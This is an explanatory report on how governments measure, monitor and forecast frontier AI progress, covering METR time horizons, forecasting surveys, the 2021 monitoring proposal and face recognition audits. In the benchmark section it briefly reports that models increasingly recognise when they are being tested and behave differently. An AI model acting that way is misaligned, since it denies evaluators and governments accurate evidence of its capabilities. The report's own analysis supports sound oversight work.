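# Measuring AI Progress and Using Forecasts in Government Policy on Advanced AI

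## What governments need to know about AI progress, and how they find out now

Governments have to decide which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems to test before release, what the companies that build them must disclose, how to prepare for job losses or AI-assisted cyberattacks, and whether some development should slow down. Most of these decisions depend on how capable the best systems are, how quickly they are improving, and what they will probably be able to do by the time a new rule takes effect. Some researchers test what the systems can do and track how that changes. Others forecast future developments and estimate how likely they are.

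The AI systems discussed here are general-purpose models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data and can then write software, solve mathematics problems or answer questions about chemistry. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

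Governments started a long way behind in AI expertise. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one attempt to catch up. When its chair arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Within a year, the institute had more than 30 researchers.

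### Why AI is hard to plan for

Governments have trouble keeping up with AI partly because the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes this point and gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Training compute was a fair proxy for capability while bigger training runs were the main way to get better models. Developers have since learned to get large gains by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

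Developers also hold much of the evidence that governments need. They know what data went into a model, what went wrong during its development and how it did on internal tests, while outsiders mostly do not. They have systems in-house that are more capable than anything the public can use.

This matters most for AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of developing further AI systems. If it goes far enough, AI progress could speed up. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that companies use such systems internally first, so much of this automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. The group includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They cite Anthropic's own count, in which the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision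 rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year, up to August 2026. Governments know that number because Anthropic chose to publish it. Chan and colleagues say that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside the companies or do not specify which indicators to report.

Companies have defensible reasons for withholding some of this information, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping their models secure. Disclosure is also growing. China, the EU and the US have all begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, transparency duties and incident reporting, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how useful these will be.

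Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but AI may cause harm while they wait for conclusive evidence. Probably the strongest reason to spend public money on better measurement is that it could shorten this wait, though it would not remove the dilemma. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments need warning before developers build systems that can automate AI research, not just before they build directly catastrophic ones.

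### Measuring, monitoring and forecasting

People easily confuse measuring, monitoring and forecasting, which need different methods. Measuring means establishing what AI systems can do now. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to see how the result changes. Forecasting means stating what systems will do, by when, and with what probability.

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, has examples of both measuring and monitoring. In AISI's tests that year, models succeeded at around 50% of apprentice-level cyber security tasks, according to the UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The 50% figure is a measurement, and comparing it with the 2023 figure, which was under 9%, is monitoring. The government added that the report was "not a prediction about the future".

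*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is one source of predictions about AI progress. The median expert on FRI's panel gave a 50% probability that by 2030 an AI model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. FRI develops forecasting methods and tests them in large experiments. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, led much of the earlier research on judging the accuracy of predictions.

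Most measurement of AI progress rests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation whose data Bengio and colleagues use for several of their charts, compiles the scores of leading models on many of them. A high score can mislead if the questions were in the model's training data. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently. Tests are also tidier than real work. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment, with tools from 2025 or earlier, in which AI help slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although they believed it was making them more productive. Even when scores are accurate, it is hard to say which score on which benchmark should worry a government because, as *The Closing Window* acknowledges, research on how AI could cause serious harm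 is young.

Monitoring needs an indicator, a quantity that someone measures the same way again and again, so that change over time can be read off it. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, explained the point with car engines in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020). Had manufacturers never settled on horsepower, one could advertise 100,000 "foxpower" and another 700,000 "flypower", and buyers would have no way to compare them. (The following year he and Jess Whittlestone proposed that governments do this kind of monitoring themselves.)

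Indicators of AI capability become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on a well-known set of undergraduate-level exam questions. A curve that flattens near the top of its scale looks like a slowdown, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. An alternative is to measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, publishes such a measure, called a "time horizon". Agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but people have to keep writing longer tasks.

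AI research automation has no agreed indicator yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists some candidates, such as the share of code changes or experiments that AI agents complete. It leaves open which indicators companies should report at a minimum, and how they could regularly update regulators without revealing proprietary information.

A forecaster has to estimate the probability that a trend will continue, slow down or speed up. AISI found that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. If that trend held, the length would double four and a half times in the three years that a law might take to go from first draft to entry into force. The law would then apply to systems that can handle tasks about 23 times as long as those possible when it was drafted. But Bengio and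 colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or stalls, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically, and they find little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

### Intuition in government practice

Much official thinking about the future of AI still relies on intuition, meaning that informed people say what they expect in ordinary language and nobody scores their predictions afterwards. A legislature may hold a hearing where executives, academics and campaigners give their views. Or a leader may ask a panel for a report. President Trump has commissioned one on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Predictions in these settings tend to take the form "AGI is near" or "AGI is far off". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or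 exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions differ a good deal.

A witness can raise a danger that no benchmark covers, and a sceptical legislator can press on a weak answer. But the people involved often have a stake in the outcome. Ray Perrault, one of the creators of Stanford's AI Index, a public compilation of data on AI, told Stanford HAI in 2020 that people who want more government funding may have incentives to bring numbers that show underinvestment, while others may bring numbers to show that the money is already coming in. Predictions such as "near" or "far off" also don't specify a date, so a witness who turns out to be wrong can come back the next year with the same standing as one who turns out to be right.

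### Turning "AGI is near" into a forecast

To score a statement about AGI, someone has to specify what counts as AGI, by when it will arrive, how likely that is, and who decides whether it has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2026 for a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions.

In this question, AGI means a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional (by 2025 standards) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Experts forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% probability of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert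 gave 2050 as the median year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Multiplying through gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. People who think AGI is near and people who think it is far off could both cite them. But a minister can do more with a one-in-five chance by 2039 than with either claim, for example by asking how much it would be worth spending now to be ready in that case.

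A system that could do most office jobs very well and a handful of them badly would not meet this definition. Someone with a looser definition could therefore give a much earlier date without disagreeing with the panel about the technology.

The question also has an obvious weakness, because it may take decades to settle, and the panel will then settle it by vote. The same survey also asked what the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, will be by the end of 2026, which published data will settle much sooner. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, had reported that the best systems completed 25-minute software tasks at that success rate. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview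 of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts', with seven months of the year remaining.

A single miss would not discredit a forecaster, since events given a 20% probability should happen one time in five. Over many questions, however, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. One cannot check it from a hearing transcript full of terms like "near" and "far off" instead of probabilities.

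### Four questions for every case

Good measurements and well-calibrated forecasts can still make no difference to policy. So it helps to ask the same questions about every law, test programme or survey: who measures or forecasts, what access they have to the systems and to the companies' own data, what they publish, and what decision follows from the result.

METR, for instance, gets most of its funding from donations and accepts none from AI companies. But it relies on those companies for access and free usage, which they could presumably withdraw. It publishes its results so that governments, companies and the public can make informed decisions. AISI is part of the UK government and works directly with developers to test leading models, in some cases before release. It also publishes results, but ministers don't have to act on any particular score. The UK government describes AISI's Trends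 Report as a source of data for decision makers and says it is not meant to make policy recommendations.

The answers currently look worse for AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ABC News reported in November 2026 under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets, and has no permanent head. Its access to models has rested on voluntary agreements with the companies. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that centre officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it might bring the centre more prominence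 and perhaps more money. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As for what decision follows from the centre's tests, the administration has so far asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and it has not said how it will monitor compliance.

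## The 2021 proposal for government monitoring of AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made a general case for spending public money on AI measurement, and several later plans build on it. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jack Clark had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that governments would monitor under the proposal.

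### The argument

Whittlestone and Clark start from the fact that companies develop and deploy AI faster than governments can respond. Their examples from 2021 include Clearview AI's face recognition service, deepfakes, biased image and language systems, and recommendation algorithms that may radicalise viewers.

Whittlestone and Clark then claim that a lack of detailed and timely information causes many of these problems or makes them worse. Officials mostly learn about AI by calling together panels of experts, which is slow and irregular. Whittlestone and Clark accept that a panel is sometimes the best method, especially for a very new subject. But without continuous monitoring, officials often won't notice that they need one.

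Much of the missing information already exists. Researchers publish scores on shared tests such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and they have measures for the quality of synthetic images and the fairness of some systems. They also post most of their papers online, where anyone can count them. Some progress is also predictable. The technologies that were affecting society in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade, and "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, gave a rough idea of how systems not yet built would perform.

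So governments should hire people and build tools to collect and interpret this data. They could then regulate faster, or step in earlier with measures lighter than regulation.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that governments are slow because they lack information. Legislatures can also be slow because of procedure, lobbying or honest disagreement, and better data would not fix any of those. Whittlestone and Clark say that information would make many of the problems easier to solve and would speed up regulation, but they don't estimate how much of the delay it would remove.

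### Inflation and traffic

Governments already use statistics to make decisions in other areas. Whittlestone and Clark cite the use of inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a review by a British research institute, also uses the inflation example, in which statisticians turn thousands of prices into a single estimate that the public can follow and ministers can act on.

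The comparison is good in one respect, because a single inflation figure or traffic count is not very useful unless somebody collects it the same way for years. A panel of experts that meets once cannot produce a record like that.

AI progress is harder to measure than prices or traffic in other ways. Anyone can look up a price in a shop or count lorries from a bridge, but much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside companies. AI benchmarks also saturate quickly. Statisticians have to update the basket of goods behind an inflation index too, but shopping habits change more slowly. Benchmarks also measure what ministers want to know less directly than traffic counts measure what road planners want to know. *Catherine Aiken's Testimony Before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* makes a similar point. Aiken, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging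 Technology (CSET), said that publications, benchmark scores and patents have come to define AI progress, though they are only steps towards economic and social benefits.

The most important difference is probably that a central bank with an inflation target knows roughly what to do when inflation exceeds it, while no government has an equivalent response to a benchmark score.

### What governments would measure

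Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test systems already on the market for bias, dangerous uses and robustness, meaning how well a system copes with conditions unlike those it was trained on. Governments would also track research. Computer vision, for example, made up 31.7% of AI preprints on the main online archive in 2020. Governments can count papers to see which fields are getting attention, and use benchmark scores to see whether that research is producing better systems. A field with many papers and little progress may need a different kind of funding.

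Officials would assess how mature AI is in the areas that matter to their government. The UK might do this for medical diagnosis, where the National Health Service has valuable data. A security agency might compare AI that attacks software with AI that defends it, and fund defence if attack was improving faster. Finally, governments would track who controls the talent, computing power and data that go into AI. Large concentrations of computing power could be an early sign of who is about to build a very capable system.

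Some subjects, such as robotics, had no good measure. Amazon held a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items off shelves and stow them. As Whittlestone and Clark understood it, the company ended the contest because it was disappointed with the progress. They suggest that governments might develop better robot tests themselves, since robotics affects both jobs and military power.

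They recommend starting with small pilot projects, each of which answers a question that some part of government is already asking:

| What the government wants to know | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| Where harmful bias comes from | Check whom AI datasets represent and pay for data to fill the gaps |
| How the country compares with others | Analyse research papers and technical results by country |
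| How fast an important field is moving | Run competitions, for example to find flaws in widely used vision systems |
| How to speed up commercial use | Fund better assessment methods in commercially important fields |
| How jobs may change | Track the use of AI for particular economic tasks |
| What harm AI is doing | Record incidents nationally |
| Which sectors use AI | Count deployed systems, or spending, by sector |
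| Whom to regulate | Track each actor's share of talent, computing power and data |

None of these pilots involves testing a model before its release.

Whittlestone and Clark want the core of the work done inside government because civil servants who work near policymakers are more likely to measure what policymakers need, and they pick up technical skills that other departments can use. The government can also reuse its own tools for new questions without depending on a supplier. Universities and companies could still do much of the work under contract, as long as the government sets the objectives and keeps the main datasets and search tools. Whittlestone and Clark say the obvious way to fail is to set up a measurement body with no real connection to decision-makers.

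### Face recognition testing at NIST

The proposal's main example of successful government measurement is work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST developed a dataset and a method that an academic audit called Gender Shades built on in 2018. The audit found that commercial face analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response.

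NIST published the results of a much larger test in December 2019. It had run 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from State Department, Homeland Security and FBI databases. The team counted false positives, where the software mistakes two people for one, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Because the photographs came with age, sex, and race or country of birth, the team could calculate error rates for each group.

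NIST reported that when the software compared one photograph with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. But some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, and in database searches, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. These findings make it hard for a developer to claim that the gap is unavoidable.

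Whittlestone and Clark called this a periodic audit and wanted a continuous one. NIST has moved in that direction with *FRTE Demographics*, a set of public tables last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches three in every 100,000 pairs of different people overall, then lists the lowest and highest false match rates for any demographic group and the ratio between them. Patrick Grother, who led the 2019 study, described large improvements in a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). In his example, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while one from 2024 and another from 2025 matched them easily.

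Developers take part in the NIST tests for free, and a good rank helps them sell their products. The French company Idemia was advertising its first-place results in August 2026, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). Whittlestone and Clark had expected public rankings to make companies compete like this, though rankings can also lead them to focus on the score itself.

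NIST needs very little access. It runs the software developers submit without looking inside, and it keeps its test photographs private. It publishes the results but does not certify anything or test finished commercial products. Buyers decide how to use the results. General-purpose AI is harder to test this way. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, and the US government owns millions of labelled examples. Nobody has a similar answer key for whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

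### When officials have the measurements

A later British case tests the claim that better information leads to better government. In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the algorithm that police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. Whittlestone and Clark had named NPL as the kind of body that could do such measurement. Tom Quinn reported that NPL found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

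The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (2026), that the Home Office had the draft findings by March 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, draws on police documents to describe what followed. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the score that the software needed to report a match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

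The results came out in December 2025, 21 months after the draft reached the Home Office. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had only just heard about the bias, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stresses that trained staff check every match. The department has bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

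The government had paid a respected laboratory for good measurements, but for more than a year they made little lasting difference. Publishing them earlier would probably have helped, because the regulator and the public could have objected when the police lowered the threshold again.

### The limit on access

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say that governments would study what is commercially available and would have no more access to company information than an ordinary customer. They make a partial exception for security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

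This was a reasonable limit in 2021. NIST had found serious problems without seeing any source code, and other people can check a test of a product on sale. Companies, including Clark's own, would also have had less reason to object.

Having only a customer's access would be a serious handicap for a government now, because so much happens inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. A government with only that access would first see a model when it went on sale, and would learn about automated AI research only when a company chose to publish something. To see more, an outsider needs an arrangement like the one METR has had at Anthropic.

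### How later plans changed it

Within months, Clark and two CSET colleagues tried out part of the proposal. *Measuring AI Development* (Clark, Miller and Gelles, 2021) combined CSET's map of scientific papers, which shows the research topics that are growing, with a closer look at benchmark results. It applied this method to image synthesis, speaker recognition and re-identification (recognising the same person on different cameras).

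US agencies were testing AI only occasionally, and CSET proposed monitoring the whole field continuously. CSET says it is not forecasting, and its proposal is less ambitious than FUSE, a US intelligence programme that ran from 2010 to 2017 and aimed to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents. Because CSET's method relies on published research, it will miss research that companies don't publish.

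In June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a way around the limit on access in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They asked frontier developers to voluntarily send the UK government "training run reports". A company would file a report before it began training a large model, ideally at least a month ahead, and update it during training, a month before release and after release. Each report would cover the computing power used and the results of capability tests, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks and weapon design. One policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and security officials.

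That same week, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the UK early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone argue that this access would not replace the reports. Officials could not yet run some of the companies' tests themselves, and using a finished model does not reveal how much computing power went into it. Companies can also report on a model before it exists. The two main risks they see are that secrets could leak and that companies might stop running tests that could produce embarrassing results. To prevent the second, they suggest that the government make promises about how it will use the information, and possibly give companies some protection from liability.

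The Ada Lovelace Institute went further a month later and argued that the government could make disclosure compulsory if companies did not volunteer it. The government could also require cloud providers to collect documentation from customers who train models. The institute also gave regulators a larger role, because a medicines regulator, for example, already understands diagnostic tools and the companies that sell them. It listed methods that regulators use in other industries, such as inspections, incident reports and rewards for whistleblowers. A central body would deal directly with the developers of general-purpose models, because those models don't fall neatly within one regulator's area.

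The 2021 proposal called for three pilots to start immediately: a national record of AI harms, regular data on the use of computing power, and advance notice of large training runs. In a survey it cites, 96% of 51 experts, some of them from the leading companies, agreed that developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a later paper by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, also addresses reporting by developers.

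### The three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen in the coming years if governments did not adopt their proposal. They gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score the predictions properly. Governments have also done some of what the proposal called for, since the UK has AISI and NIST kept testing. This makes the predictions harder to judge, because they assumed that governments would not act on the proposal.

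The 2021 proposal predicted that private interests would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI that harms other people, and that governments would lack the tools to deal with it. The police algorithm partly fits this prediction. It was a commercial product, and forces used it for years before the independent test. But Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office's own tests had found more false positives for women in 2022, so a lack of measurement does not explain why it stayed in use. There is also no sign that the supplier set out to exploit the lack of measurement. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute did find in 2023 that consistent tests for bias and other social effects were still missing.

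The 2021 proposal also predicted that the gap between what companies and governments knew about AI would grow, so that new products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, badly informed laws. The prediction of a growing gap has held up well. OpenAI had described the design and computing needs of earlier models but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. CDT (2025), a US civil liberties group, still called the public's view into AI companies inadequate. The AI Disclosures Project (2025) argued that existing public disclosure standards do not cover the core of the AI market, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

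The claim about hurried laws is more doubtful. Mulani and Whittlestone call the policy response to ChatGPT "hasty and panicked", but their examples are reactions from privacy regulators and education officials, who were not writing laws. The EU had already proposed its AI regulation when the 2021 paper came out. The US seems to have acted late rather than hurriedly, since a House committee approved a bill to put the federal AI testing centre into law only in June 2026.

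They also predicted that others would fill the gap, most likely privately funded organisations that would measure what suited narrow commercial interests. Others did, but some of the best known, such as METR and Epoch AI, are nonprofits. But some of the most important numbers now come from developers, such as Anthropic's figure for the share of its own research done by AI.

### Why not leave it to others?

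Nonprofits already monitor AI, so it is fair to ask why taxpayers should pay for government monitoring. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed seven existing monitors and found problems with all of them. Venture capitalists write the *State of AI Report*. Stanford's AI Index comes out once a year and goes out of date quickly. The AI Incident Database depends on news stories and user reports, so it probably misses common but minor failures. Epoch AI has to estimate what companies don't disclose and cannot see unreleased models. The European Commission's AI Watch, the public monitor in the group, focused on Europe, and its dashboards did not use live data.

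There is also a general economic reason for public funding. Anyone can use a published indicator without paying for it, so indicators are hard to sell, and private monitors end up relying on donors, volunteers or customers with interests of their own. Governments can fund indicators through taxes and require companies to hand over data. The benefits also spread in ways that are hard to plan, as when Gender Shades built on NIST's earlier work.

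Whittlestone and Clark also argue that a government function with a legal mandate should outlast a think tank's project, but this now looks less certain. NIST's face recognition programme is still running, but the federal AI testing centre has stopped publishing research, while METR and Epoch AI continue to publish theirs. The think tank IFP wants the centre to receive at least $84 million a year. Public funding seems most justified where the work needs legal powers or government data. For other work, a government could pay groups that already do it well, provided it has people who can judge the results.

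Others doubt that officials can keep up at all. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman accept that government institutions are slow to adapt and that most of the people who understand AI best are building and selling it. They see a role for markets but question whether markets are enough. Clark himself co-wrote a plan that relies on the private sector. In *Regulatory Markets*, he and Hadfield propose that AI companies buy regulatory services from government-licensed private regulators. The government would set the goals, and the private regulators would work out how to meet them. The government would still need measurement to find out whether they had met them.

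The Ada Lovelace Institute's review gives the sceptics some support, citing interviews in which almost two thirds of regulators said they had badly underestimated what it takes to run a "sandbox", a scheme for trying out new products under supervision. But AISI's early hiring shows that a government can build expertise quickly. Mulani and Whittlestone also suggest borrowing experts from outside. Their proposed team of three could have read companies' reports, but not repeated the tests in them.

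## Time horizons and capability indexes as public indicators

A government that tests AI systems or funds testing gets thousands of separate results, but ministers need a simpler measure to compare from year to year. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index each reduce a model's results to a single number. METR expresses this number in minutes or hours of human work, while Epoch uses points on its own scale.

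### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering and machine learning. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

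METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled human. It hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, who spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR takes a task's length to be the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average that suits numbers differing by large multiples. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those would take.

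An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR converts each result into a pass or a fail, regardless of how long the AI takes. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results, which gives the AI's chance of success for any task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the time humans take, so going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%, respectively.

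Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that period, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

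A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

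### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original set of tasks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. METR's formula for the chance of success, p, on a task of length t can be written as:

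p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, 289 minutes, and β is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For p to be 80%, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4. The 80% horizon is 27 minutes, so t/h is 27/289, or about 0.093. The slope is therefore log(0.25) / log(0.093), or about 0.58. With that slope, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles.

An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes. (480/289)^0.58 is about 1.35, and 1 / 2.35 is about 43%. The same calculation gives a value for any other length:

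| Task length for a human | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |

So the model can have a record horizon of almost five hours and still fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. The 11% in the last row is not believable, because none of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours and the formula is extrapolating a shallow curve beyond the data. Estimates for very short tasks have a similar problem. The formula puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

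The relevant point on the curve depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to automate a task needs high reliability, because mistakes are serious and may be hard to spot. A security agency worried about AI-assisted hacking may care more about the horizon at a 50% success rate or lower, because an attacker can often try again.

The 50% and 80% horizons can also give different impressions of progress. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter.

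### How the choice of period changes a projection

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and published doubling times for three periods. The table applies each doubling time to a horizon of 12 hours, about what METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 that March.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 12-hour horizon one year later |
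|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours |

The slowest trend leads to tasks that take a person a little over a working week, and the fastest leads to tasks that take more than a month. The gap is much larger after two years, when the time horizon will have grown about 13-fold on the slowest trend and almost 300-fold on the fastest.

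These doubling times are all calculated correctly, but they cover different periods. Using the long period provides more data but requires assuming that progress in 2019 is relevant to progress now. An estimate from the short period is more current but is based on fewer models. Even within one period, the uncertainty is considerable. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which means that time horizons grow by a factor of about 5 to 11 a year.

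The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect the slower trend to return. It attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Companies could expand this quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budgets, but they cannot keep expanding it at that rate once it is a large part. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, though it said progress could also speed up if AI started to help with AI research. An official who reports one doubling time implicitly takes a side on which trend will hold, so it would be better to publish projections using several doubling times.

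An error that changes every horizon by the same factor matters less than an error in the trend. If every horizon were ten times too long, a given capability would arrive about 3.3 doublings later than expected, which is about 23 months with the 207-day doubling time or ten months with the 89-day one. This is why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

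The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Moving to the new task set cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

### How much error there is in a single horizon

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, the confidence intervals for the best models are very wide. In version 1.1, the horizon for Opus 4.5 was about 5.3 hours, with an interval of about 2.8 to 12.2 hours. In the first version, the interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 21.

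METR corrected a mistake in its calculations on March 3, 2026. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a curve that is too shallow gives a 50% horizon that is too long, and the correction shortened recent ones by up to 20%. It also made 80% horizons longer in general. (The Opus 4.5 figures in the worked example come from before the correction, so the true slope is probably a little steeper than 0.58.)

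In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry concluded that the choice of tasks is the largest source of error in time horizon estimates, and that it often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting a different but equally reasonable curve could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and double some 80% horizons.

One of Barry's tests shows that a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed all of those failures to successes and fitted the curve again, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

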